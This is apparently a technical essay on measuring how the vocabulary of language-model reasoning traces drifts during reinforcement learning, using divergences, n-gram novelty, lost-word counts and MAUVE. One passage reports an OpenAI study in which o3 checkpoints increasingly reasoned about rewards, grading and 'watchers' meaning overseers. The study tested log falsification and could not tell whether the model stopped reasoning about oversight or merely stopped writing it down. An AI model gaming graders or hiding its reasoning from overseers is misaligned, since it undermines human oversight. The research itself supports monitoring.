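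Adding more text is not, by itself, a practical way to fix the bias. In Google's collection of digitised books, which has about a billion words per year, the bias was still around 10% of the measured divergence between different years' vocabularies. Gerlach and colleagues also tried more sophisticated estimators, which generally reduced the bias but did not make it shrink faster as samples grew. It is better to measure the bias directly, using the random splits that give the baseline spread, with each half as large as the samples being compared.

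The bias depends on how many distinct words the model uses as well as on sample size, so using samples of equal size at every checkpoint does not quite cancel it. If training narrows the model's vocabulary, the bias will fall, and that fall may hide some real drift. A developer should therefore repeat the splits at each checkpoint.

### Phrases and sentence structure

Word counts ignore word order. Suppose one checkpoint always writes "no wait" where a later one writes "wait no". The divergence between their word distributions is zero because they use the same words equally often, but the divergence between their two-word phrase distributions is at its maximum because they have no phrases in common. With unlimited text, longer n-grams could never show less divergence than shorter ones, because the frequencies of longer n-grams determine the frequencies of shorter ones.

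The amount of text needed rises steeply with phrase length. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word phrases and a trillion three-word phrases. Gerlach and colleagues note that n-gram frequencies are also heavy-tailed. Most five-word runs in a sample of 100,000 words occur only once, so two samples from an unchanged model would share few of them and seem almost unrelated. A reasonable compromise is to compute the total from single words and use two- and three-word phrases only for the ranked list, leaving out phrases that occur in just a few traces.

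*Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) used log-odds ratios to compare the reasons that people and models gave for psychiatric diagnoses, trying phrases of one to three words. After removing stop words (very common words such as "the" and "but"), it found single words the most informative. Monroe and colleagues advise against removing stop words, since this would have deleted "her" from the abortion speeches. Much of the style of reasoning traces comes from small words such as "so" and "but", so it makes sense to keep them and use the z-scores to account for their high frequency.

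It can also help to separate word choice from sentence structure. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, proposed a measure for each. Content words are those that carry most of the meaning, mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For a text x with m content words $w_1,\dots,w_m$, vocabulary drift from a reference corpus R is

$$V(x)=-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln P_R(w_i)$$

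where $P_R(w)$ is the share of w among the content words of R. The measure is high when the text uses content words that are rare in the reference. For structural drift, a program first replaces each of the n words in the text with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The measure is then

$$S(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P_R(t_i\mid t_{i-4},\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where $t_i$ is the i-th part of speech, and the probability comes from runs of five in the reference. "Yesterday, I was surprised by a dog" and "Usually, she is recognized by the audience" have different content words but nearly the same structure.

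Like any average log probability under a reference, both measures can make repetitive text look closer to the reference than it is. For whole samples of traces, a developer can avoid this by computing the Jensen-Shannon divergence once over content words alone and once over runs of parts of speech. Comparing runs of parts of speech takes much less text than comparing phrases, because the standard set of 17 categories that Chang and colleagues used allows only 4,913 different runs of three.

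The two divergences can point to different kinds of drift. If a model starts dropping "the" and "is", as people do in notes, the structure changes a lot and the content words hardly at all. If it starts using strange nouns in ordinary sentences, the reverse happens. In practice the measures overlap somewhat. Chang and colleagues found correlations of 0.10 to 0.50 between their measures, which include a third for changes in meaning, on product reviews and a task about the logical relation between sentences. They did not test reasoning traces, where garbled text and formulas could also make the program label words wrongly.

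### Counts of reflective words during training

*DeepSeek-R1* reports the best-known word counts from reasoning traces. Three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The combined count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

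These are counts, not rates, so part of the rise may come from longer traces. They also don't show that reinforcement learning introduced the words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" when run on 500 mathematics problems. R1-Zero reflected more often, but responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

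Kou and colleagues traced the origin of "wait" across many more models. They examined 18 runs of outcome-based training, starting from base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the runs the rate of "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. In OLMo-3, the word came from the training data. Its rate was about 0.04 per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 after the next stage, which included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0, before it fell to 12.4 by the end.

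Training does not always make the word more frequent, even when the base model already uses it. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own recipe, the word's rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. In the developers' run, it had risen to 1.58 times its starting value by the same step.

The measured increase in a word's frequency also depends on the sampling temperature. Over training, the rate of "wait" in OLMo-3 grew about 2.5-fold at a temperature of 1 and fifteenfold at 0.6, where it rose from 5.1 to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens. At the lower temperature, 29.1% of the final checkpoint's responses reached the length limit, so repetitive text may account for some of the difference.

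A fixed word list can miss other words that serve the same purpose. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, a model trained on another model's reasoning traces, used "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, but it opened sentences with "but" 98.3 times and "perhaps" 28.1 times. Someone who searched only for "wait" would conclude that this model rarely expresses hesitation. Ranking the whole vocabulary by z-score avoids guessing which words to count.

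### Excess vocabulary

Another way to find changed words without a list drawn up in advance is to compare each word's frequency with what past usage would suggest. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) did this for biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looking for words that had become more common than expected. If past usage suggests that 1% of abstracts should contain a word and 6% do, something new must account for about 5% of abstracts. From the excess of style words that language models favour, they estimated that authors had used such models on at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts in the database PubMed. This is a lower bound because it leaves out model-assisted abstracts that contain none of these words.

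*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) compares observed with expected frequencies for 379 marker words. It reports an excess of these words in 89% of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentage, because it comes from a different method and covers full papers. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) extends the approach to Korean and adjusts it for the language's word structure.

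The method is easy to apply to training runs, with checkpoints in place of years. A word's expected frequency is its frequency at the first checkpoint, or a value extrapolated from the trend over several early ones. Counting the share of traces that contain a word, rather than its total occurrences, keeps one repetitive trace from dominating the result.

The share of traces that contain a given word depends strongly on trace length. If a word occurs independently at a rate of 100 per million words, about 10% of 1,000-word traces will contain it, compared with 39% of 5,000-word traces. A model that only wrote longer traces would therefore appear to overuse almost every uncommon word. Comparing windows of equal length removes this effect.

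### Words that change their meaning

A word's frequency does not show what the word refers to. The clearest published example from traces comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) examined checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. The study concerned "metagaming", which is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the story of the task.

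They looked at the model's use of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across five test scenarios. In one scenario, the model has to record readings that exceed a limit, and the test is whether it falsifies the log. Early in this stage of training, the model rarely used any of the four words in any scenario. Later checkpoints used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. "Watchers", for instance, increasingly seemed to mean whoever might be overseeing the model.

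The researchers also compared word frequencies in the traces with general web text and looked for extreme outliers. This works for words like "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear in degenerate reasoning. But "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" took extensive manual review to find. One likely reason is that they are ordinary words that could belong in a scenario. A model playing a repeated game might mention a scoreboard, so a single use looks unremarkable, and a modest rise in frequency would not stand out among thousands of other changes. In the invented table, "watchers" ranks last by z-score.

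One word can also stand for several things. METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed its tests to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest this may not be a simple mistake, because "Redwood" seems to mean nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. It occurred more often than "OpenAI" in the five scenarios. Conversely, "reward", "grade" and "score" were somewhat interchangeable in the traces, so the rate of any one word understates how much the model reasons about being graded.

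A falling count is just as ambiguous. In the log scenario, the share of traces with metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of this training to 2.7% in the released model. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing it down.

Context embeddings offer a way to test for a change of meaning without reading every use. A language model turns each occurrence of a word into a vector that depends on the surrounding text, so "sick" gets different vectors in a sentence about illness and in one where it means "very cool". If A and B are the sets of vectors for the word in two samples, the average distance between them is

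$$d=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\big(1-\cos(a,b)\big)$$

where cos(a, b) is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Chang and colleagues used this kind of distance to measure changes of meaning between datasets. It is above zero even for an unchanged word if the word has several senses, so it needs a baseline from two halves of the same sample.

Another approach is to sort the vectors into clusters, each roughly corresponding to one use of the word, and compare each cluster's share of the uses at the two checkpoints. Suppose that 90% of the uses of "watchers" at the first checkpoint fall in a cluster about guards in the story and 10% in a cluster about graders, and that the shares at the later checkpoint are 30% and 70%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then about 0.21 nats, whether or not the word has become more common.

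Kou and colleagues applied this second method to "wait" in OLMo-3. The divergence between the base model's uses of the word and the last checkpoint's was 0.05, compared with 0.002 between two halves of the base model's uses. The contexts had clearly changed, but this does not establish that the meaning had. Sentences beginning with "wait" had also shrunk from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, which may explain part of the divergence.

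In a test of what "wait" signalled, each checkpoint continued solutions whose opening steps were either correct or contained one arithmetic error. The base model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. For the last checkpoint, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word became a more sensitive sign of an error but also a more frequent false alarm, so a monitor that treats it as a sign of doubt would need recalibrating as training goes on.

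Rare words are harder to test. If "watchers" occurs only a few times at the first checkpoint, there are too few vectors to establish what it originally meant. Its uses in the reference corpus can serve as the baseline instead, although they will come from texts on different subjects.

Someone still has to read a sample of the uses, and using a language model for this is risky. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3's traces by whether they revised an earlier step. By the experts' labels, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over training. One model judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another's were close to the experts'.

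## Measuring new words and phrases, and lost ones

Frequency ratios work badly for words that occur in only one of the two bodies of text, because the ratio then depends heavily on the smoothing. It is simpler to measure how much of the text in the traces does not appear in the reference corpus, and how much of the earlier vocabulary no longer appears in the traces.

A model's token vocabulary normally stays fixed during training, so every token in a trace is an old one, and it is misleading to call this counting "novel tokens", as people sometimes do. The vocabulary includes very short pieces that the model can combine to spell almost anything. What is new can be a word built from old tokens (such as "Olso", from one of the disputed R1 traces), an unfamiliar sequence of familiar words, or a new use of an old word, which a search for absent words cannot find.

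### The out-of-reference rate

The out-of-reference rate is the share of words in the traces that never occur in the reference corpus. For a sample of N words and a reference with the set of distinct words $V_R$, it is

$$O=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[w_i\notin V_R]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the i-th word is absent from the reference and 0 if it is present. Every occurrence counts, so a new word used ten times adds ten.

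The number of distinct new words grows with the amount of text. With the exponent that Gerlach and colleagues used for English, doubling a sample adds about 48% to its distinct words. A model that merely wrote longer traces would therefore seem to be inventing vocabulary, unless the samples contained equal numbers of words. The out-of-reference rate doesn't rise with sample size in this way, but it does depend on the size of the reference, since a larger one contains more rare words. Every checkpoint therefore needs the same reference.

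Human writing also has a rate above zero, because people keep using words that any finite corpus lacks. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, predicts this rate from the reference alone. If $N_1$ words occur exactly once in a reference of N words, the chance that the next word from the same source will be new is about

$$P(\text{new})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

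This is because a word removed at random from the reference is missing from the remaining text only if it occurred once, and the chance of picking such a word is $N_1/N$. The next word from the same source should be missing from the reference with about the same probability.

Suppose a reference of 1,000,000 words contains 12,000 words that occur only once. About 1.2% of the words in further human writing should then be absent from the reference. If 1.8% of a checkpoint's words are absent from it, the excess is 0.6 percentage points, or six words in every thousand.

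That calculation treats words as independent, but real documents repeat their unusual words. A story may use a character's name 50 times when no other document uses it at all. None of those 50 occurrences counts towards $N_1$, yet a new story with its own character would add 50 out-of-reference words. Removing whole documents instead of single words corrects for this, and it means replacing $N_1$ with the total number of occurrences of words found in only one document. If words repeated within a single document add 5,000 occurrences to the 12,000 singletons, the prediction rises to 1.7% and the checkpoint's excess shrinks to 0.1 points.

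The prediction also applies only to text of the same kind as the corpus, so a trace could exceed the rate predicted from worked solutions just because its register differs. The first checkpoint's rate separates the effect of register from that of training. If that rate was already 1.5%, training has added 0.3 points, regardless of the human baseline.

### Names, numbers, code and typing errors

Most words missing from a reference are unrelated to drift. The reference will probably lack a long number such as 48,271, a variable called "maxLeftSum", or the surname of a character in a word problem. Typing errors also raise the rate of missing words in human text. Models seldom make ordinary typing errors, so a reference with many of them can set the baseline too high.

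Sorting the absent words into kinds shows how much this matters. The percentages below are invented, but they add up to the totals in the example above:

| Kind of word | Expected in human text | Found in the checkpoint's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.45% | 0.70% |
| Names | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Code identifiers | 0.10% | 0.45% |
| Typing errors | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Everything else | 0.10% | 0.45% |
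| Total | 1.20% | 1.80% |

The total rises by half, while the last category more than quadruples. Extra numbers and code add 0.60 points to the total, but fewer names and typing errors lower it by 0.35 points. A checkpoint's text could have a lower total than human writing and still contain many invented words.

Each kind needs its own filter, and the same filters have to run on the reference and the traces:

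- **Numbers:** replace each with a placeholder.
- **Code identifiers:** split them at underscores and internal capitals, so that "maxLeftSum" becomes three ordinary words.
- **Names:** drop those that come from the prompt and list the others separately. Deleting every name would have removed "Redwood" from GPT-5's traces.
- **Typing errors:** flag any word one letter away from a common word, but keep it on a separate list, because garbled spelling may itself be drift.

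After filtering, the most informative words are those that recur in traces for several unrelated prompts, since a word that occurs only once could be an accident of sampling. If a word turns up in traces for thirty different problems, it has probably become part of how the model writes.

### Phrases looked up in a large corpus

The words in "But forging above", from the GPT-5 passage, are ordinary enough to appear in any large reference corpus. The phrase therefore doesn't raise the single-word rate, even though probably few people have ever written it.

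*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) measures the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in a given corpus. Its toy example treats letters as tokens and compares "lloyd" with a corpus consisting of "hello" and "world". One of the five letters (the y), two of the four pairs, two of the three triples and both four-letter sequences are new. The share never falls as n grows, because any sequence that contains a new n-gram is itself new.

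They applied this to text from Pythia-12B, an open model trained on the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens. Human writing from after the Pile's cutoff date served as the baseline:

| Length of run | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Up to about four tokens, the model produced more new combinations than people did. Beyond that length, it copied more than people did, and many of the long copied passages were software licences and boilerplate code. Runs of two to four tokens are the most useful for finding drift, because 98% of human ten-token runs are already new, which leaves almost no room for an increase.

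The human baseline must not overlap with the indexed corpus. Merrill and colleagues first tried the Pile's own validation set but found that a quarter of its documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, so they switched to later Reddit posts and scientific papers. Text written after the index ends but before the release of ChatGPT avoids both overlap and contamination by model-written text.

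Novelty also depends on the sampling temperature. Lowering Pythia's temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the share of new ten-token sequences from 93% to 71%.

Searching a corpus of this size used to be the main obstacle. A table of every five-token run in 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and longer runs would need far more. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, in dictionary order. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the sorted list, so subtracting the place where they start from the place where they end gives the count. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for the same corpus, and returns a count in under 20 milliseconds on average, so checking 100,000 phrases one at a time would take about half an hour. Merrill and colleagues' tool, Rusty-DAWG, needs 29 bytes per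 token, but its search time does not grow with the corpus.

Both tools search for tokens, so the traces must go through the same tokenizer as the index. Otherwise a common phrase can look new only because the two tokenizers split it differently.

### Lost words

Training can also remove words. A search for new vocabulary will not detect this, and neither will a reader, who has no reason to notice that a word is missing.

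Chance alone can remove rare words when a model learns from its own output. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows this with simple n-gram models. He took about four million words of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and fitted a model that predicts each word from the previous two. He then generated a new corpus from that model, fitted another model to the result, and continued for 12 generations. By the end, 47% of the distinct words and 21% of the distinct three-word phrases remained. The figures for Jane Austen and Charles Darwin were slightly lower. Phrases vanish faster because a phrase is lost when any of its words is lost, and it can also be lost when all of them survive.

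If each word in a new corpus of M words is an independent draw, a word with probability p is missing from it with probability

$$(1-p)^M$$

For a word expected to occur once, p is 1/M and the result is about 37%. A rare word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but these models give unseen words a probability of zero, so a word that disappears by chance cannot return. Keeping some of the old text slows the losses. When each generation replaced only a quarter of the Doyle corpus, 86% of the distinct words survived.

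Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own samples, but the comparison with n-gram models is limited. A neural language model gives every token at least a small probability, so a word it has stopped using could come back. The reward also favours some traces over others, so it can remove words that are far too common to disappear by chance. Riis does not claim that transformers behave like n-gram models.

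Training can remove a common word from a model's reasoning traces. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which it used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of outcome-based training, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6% and "wait" did not occur once in 3.07 million tokens. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so the training might simply have favoured shorter text. But the word also vanished in a rerun with a longer limit, which ruled that out. The training seems to have suppressed "wait" in particular, because the more neutral opener "Next" became nearly five times as common in the same runs. When the fine-tuning traces opened their sentences with "Next" instead, 12% of its uses remained after training, compared with almost none for "wait".

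A count of zero puts an upper limit on a word's rate. If a word has rate $p$, the chance of missing it in $M$ independent tokens is $(1-p)^M$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p$ of about $3/M$, so a word absent from 3.07 million independent tokens very likely has a rate below one per million. A smaller sample gives a much looser limit, so a word the model already used can look new. Across the 18 runs that Kou and colleagues examined, the only model that used "wait" after training was one released by another team. They found the word once in 434,190 tokens from its base model. A sample of 100,000 tokens would have had roughly a 79% chance of missing it, and "wait" would then have seemed to come from reinforcement learning.

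The simplest measure of loss is the share of distinct words in a sample from the first checkpoint that also occur in a sample of equal size from a later checkpoint. Many rare words will be missing from the second sample by chance, even if the model has not changed. Suppose a repeat sample from the first checkpoint contains 70% of the original words and a sample from a later checkpoint contains 60%. Training then accounts for about 10 of the 40 percentage points lost.

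Swapping the two bodies of text in the out-of-reference rate gives the share of human words that never occur in the traces, which measures loss relative to people. The baseline is the Good-Turing estimate from the traces. The swapped rate responds to lost words and the original rate to new ones, much as the two directions of KL divergence respond to different changes.

Kinds of reasoning can become rarer too. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning and used a classifier to label passages in its traces on hard mathematics problems. Training reduced the number of passages per trace that proposed a hypothesis from 2.0 to 0.6, and the number that backtracked from 0.41 to 0.08. The "vocabulary" in the title refers to these reasoning moves, so the result does not show that the model lost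 any words. The loss of these moves may have hurt the model's performance. A bonus for correct but unusual traces restored both moves, and the model solved 36% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 29% without the bonus.

### A vocabulary known exactly

New words are much easier to identify when the developer supplies them. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 meaningless symbols to existing models and made the models reason only in those symbols, with at most 128 symbols per trace.

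The symbols had random internal representations at first, so the models needed a warm-up. In each of three rounds, a model first saw a problem, a written solution and a string of symbols. It then had to produce the answer without access to the solution, so any help from the solution had to pass through the symbols. Next, the model practised producing symbols from the problem alone. Reinforcement learning followed the warm-up, with another language model scoring the response. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 90.8% accuracy with an average of 144 tokens, including the response. A version trained to reason in words reached 92.6% with an average of 1,671.

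The warm-up began with symbols chosen uniformly at random, but by its end the model already used some far more than others. During reinforcement learning, one symbol became much more common than the rest, and several rare ones also became more common. The final frequencies fell with rank roughly as a power law, as word frequencies do in natural language. When Ramji and colleagues skipped the warm-up, the frequencies fit a power law less well, with several symbols about equally common and others hardly used.

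The out-of-reference rate of these traces is 100% at every checkpoint, so it cannot detect this change. The change can be measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two checkpoints' symbol frequencies, which needs little text because there are only 64 symbols. For samples of 100,000 independent symbols, the earlier formula for chance divergence, (k − 1)/4N, gives about 0.00016 nats.

Ramji and colleagues interpret the power law as a sign that the model reuses symbols for recurring concepts. This is weak evidence, because simple random processes can also produce power laws. In a separate, more convincing test, shuffling the symbols in each trace before the model answered cut accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, even though each symbol occurred as often as before.

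## Comparing text in embedding space with MAUVE

Word counts don't measure how similar two words are. If a model swaps "therefore" for a word it has never used before, the divergence between its old and new word frequencies is the same whether the new word is "hence" or "illusions". Embeddings can distinguish these cases because texts with similar content and style usually get similar vectors. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) uses such vectors to compare model-written text with human text. Its score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the two bodies of text are closer.

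### Two kinds of error

A model's text can differ from human writing because the model writes things that people would not, such as the same sentence over and over, or because it never writes some things that people do. Pillutla and colleagues call these Type I and Type II errors. If P is the distribution of human text and Q is the distribution of the model's text, KL(Q||P) measures the first error and KL(P||Q) measures the second.

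As in the earlier example of opening words, KL(P||Q) is infinite if the model never writes something that people do, and common ways of sampling text guarantee this. Nucleus sampling, for example, draws each token only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%, so any text containing a token outside that set has a probability of zero. Two models would both get an infinite result even if one excluded far more human text than the other.

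MAUVE avoids this by comparing P and Q with mixtures of the two:

$$R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q,\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

Since a share λ of the mixture is human text, P(x) can never exceed R(x) by more than a factor of 1/λ. It follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)\le\ln\frac1\lambda,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)\le\ln\frac1{1-\lambda}$$

If the model in the example always opened with "First", KL(P||R) would be only 0.14 nats with an equal mixture (λ = ½). The average of the two divergences at this λ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but MAUVE uses the whole range of λ.

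### From texts to a score

The calculation has seven steps:

1. Sample a few thousand texts from people and the same number from the model.
2. Embed each text with a separate language model. The 2021 paper used GPT-2 large.
3. Compress the vectors, keeping the directions in which they vary most, and scale each one to the same length.
4. Sort all the vectors, human and model together, into k clusters of near neighbours. The usual k is 500.
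5. Count the share of human texts and the share of model texts in each cluster. These two histograms stand in for P and Q.
6. For each of many values of λ, compute the two divergences from the mixture and plot the point

$$\Big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

7. Measure the area under the curve through these points.

Once the texts have been embedded, the rest takes one to three minutes on a single processor core for 5,000 model texts.

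A case with two clusters shows how the numbers behave. Suppose human texts fall into the clusters in the proportions P = (0.5, 0.5) and model texts in the proportions Q = (0.9, 0.1), the same figures as for the opening words. With an equal mixture, KL(P||R) is again about 0.087 nats and KL(Q||R) about 0.116. The 2021 paper sets the scaling constant c to 5, so the coordinates are

$$e^{-5\times0.116}\approx0.56,\qquad e^{-5\times0.087}\approx0.65$$

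Other mixtures give other points on the curve:

| Human share of the mixture, λ | KL(Q‖R) | KL(P‖R) | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.365 | (0.96, 0.16) |
| 0.5 | 0.116 | 0.087 | (0.56, 0.65) |
| 0.9 | 0.307 | 0.003 | (0.22, 0.98) |

The area under the full curve is about 0.67. With c = 1, the same two histograms would score 0.98, so a MAUVE score means little unless c is known. The constant also determines the lowest possible score. With c = 5, if the two bodies of text share no clusters, the points are ((1 − λ)⁵, λ⁵) and the area is 1/252, or about 0.004.

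Changing c does not affect which of two models scores higher when one model's curve lies entirely above the other's. Pillutla and colleagues state that the order never changes, but a different c could in principle reverse it if the curves cross. It is safest to keep c at 5 for every checkpoint in a series.

Divergence curves do cross in practice, and texts that differ in real ways can then get nearly the same score. In the 2021 tests on news articles, the smallest Grover model scored 0.700 with ordinary sampling and 0.701 with nucleus sampling, but ordinary sampling produced more degenerate text and nucleus sampling covered less of what people write. Swapping P and Q leaves the score unchanged, so it can't show whether a reasoning model has started writing in strange ways or stopped writing in some ordinary ones. To distinguish these, a developer should also report KL(Q||R) and KL(P||R),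 where R is the equal mixture of P and Q.

### The original validation

In the 2021 tests, versions of GPT-2 continued web pages and stories, and Grover wrote news articles from headlines. The models generated 5,000 texts in each setting, each at most 1,024 tokens long (512 for stories), and the tests compared these with what people had written from the same starting points.

MAUVE reproduced several known differences in quality. The largest version of GPT-2 scored 0.016 when it always picked the most likely token, which makes it repeat itself. It scored 0.882 with ordinary sampling and 0.940 with nucleus sampling. Scores also fell as texts grew longer, which fits GPT-2's tendency to become less coherent.

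One test used text designed to fool simpler measures. The model began with random tokens, then chose later ones to match the perplexity of human writing, a measure of how predictable text is to a language model. The resulting gibberish had nearly the same perplexity as human writing, but its MAUVE score was below 0.06.

Pillutla and colleagues compared MAUVE with human judgement by asking 214 crowdworkers to read pairs of web-text continuations of up to 256 tokens and choose which was more human-like, more interesting and more sensible. They ranked eight combinations of model size and sampling method by these choices and compared the rankings with MAUVE's. The rank correlation was 0.95 for human-like, 0.81 for interesting and 0.86 for sensible. The corresponding correlations for perplexity were 0.81, 0.64 and 0.74.

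These correlations are based on only eight points. A longer follow-up, *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022), used smoothed histograms and let each score vary by one standard deviation in whichever direction lowered the correlation most. The three correlations dropped to 0.86, 0.71 and 0.76.

A high score also left plenty of room for improvement. The best combination in the 2021 paper scored 0.940, but on the raters' scale human writing was 32 points above it and GPT-2 medium with nucleus sampling was only 19 points below it. The follow-up therefore recommends using MAUVE to compare models and giving little weight to the absolute score. It also warns that subtle differences are much harder to measure than the large ones in these tests. The differences between two neighbouring checkpoints are likely to be subtle.

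### What the clusters leave out

MAUVE compares clusters as a substitute for comparing texts. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, show what the substitution costs. The divergence between two distributions of text splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{text}}\|Q_{\text{text}})=\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{cluster}}\|Q_{\text{cluster}})+\text{average KL within clusters}$$

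MAUVE ignores the second part. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the cluster version can understate the difference but not overstate it. If a model's wording changes but each trace stays in the same cluster, the histograms do not change.

Pimentel and colleagues tested how much this matters by altering human text. They split 5,000 human-written web articles into two halves, changed one half and measured its divergence from the other:

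- Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" made almost no difference. The damaged text came out closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's output did.
- Cutting each article to a third of its length made more difference than deleting those words.
- Exchanging the first halves of different articles, which destroys coherence, raised the divergence noticeably.
- Deleting all stop words, or shuffling all the words, made the text look utterly different.

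The first result is a problem for anyone studying reasoning traces, because a model under pressure to be brief might drop these words. MAUVE might miss this change, although a part-of-speech comparison would detect it.

Pimentel and colleagues also disagreed with MAUVE's inventors about why it works. They argued that its success comes from the clusters and that the curve is unnecessary. Every divergence they tried matched human judgement better when they computed it on clusters than from simple models of five-word sequences. On clusters, the Jensen-Shannon divergence did slightly better than the area under MAUVE's curve.

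In their follow-up, Pillutla and colleagues argue that the clusters aren't essential either. They estimated the same score from the same kind of vectors without clustering, for instance by looking at each text's nearest neighbours or by training a classifier. With suitable settings, these versions ranked the models almost as the clustered version did (correlations of at least 0.95). When they replaced the vectors with direct measures of shared word sequences, the worst-case correlation with judgements of how human-like the text was fell to 0.50 or lower. They attribute the score's success to the embedding. The comparison was slightly uneven, since the word-sequence versions were slow and used only 200 or 800 texts, but the low correlations are consistent with Pimentel and colleagues' results for five-word sequences.

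The two groups agree that the choice of divergence matters little. In the follow-up, the other divergences, including one computed only at the equal mixture, ranked the models almost exactly as MAUVE did. A developer who already reports Jensen-Shannon divergences for words could therefore report one for clusters too, without computing the curve. The result would be in nats, with no scaling constant. The finding about missing articles holds whichever group is right.

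### Applying MAUVE to reasoning traces

None of these papers applies MAUVE to reasoning traces or to successive checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run. The evidence comes from web pages, news and stories, so using MAUVE on traces depends on several choices that nobody has validated for such text.

Length is the most urgent of these. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots to write 52 short passages of engineering documentation for a fictional unmanned vehicle and compared them with passages by human experts. With two sets of prompts, no chatbot scored above 0.0003. A third set specified the length of each answer, for example "no more than four sentences", and the scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.99.

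The content was still poor. In the set that scored 0.99, the chatbot estimated that one vehicle would cost $383 million, while the experts had allowed $0.6 million. The exact scores deserve little weight because 52 passages is a tiny sample. Topcu and colleagues must also have used a constant other than 5, which cannot produce scores below 0.004. But a jump of this size shows that a difference in length can outweigh all other differences, and traces often grow longer during outcome-based training.

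Long traces also don't fit into the embedding model. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, about the first eighth of an 8,000-token trace, and the example code in the 2021 paper cuts texts to 256 tokens. The score would then not reflect illegible passages that come late in a trace. Taking equal windows from each trace, as for word counts, avoids this if each position is scored separately. Pooling the windows would make the sample look larger than it is, because windows from the same trace are not independent.

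The follow-up recommends texts of at least 256 tokens and preferably 512. Many worked solutions to school problems and many think-aloud transcripts are shorter than that. Joining several solutions together to reach that length would create texts that no person wrote. When the human texts are too short, a developer can instead use the first checkpoint's traces as P and measure how far later checkpoints have moved from them.

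The choice of embedding model seems to matter less, at least on ordinary text. Replacing GPT-2 with another language model, RoBERTa, left the ranking of models almost unchanged. Even GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector and averages those vectors, agreed with human raters as well as GPT-2 did. But GloVe ignores word order. A word missing from its vocabulary only pulls the average towards zero, so GloVe would be poor at detecting invented words such as "Olso".

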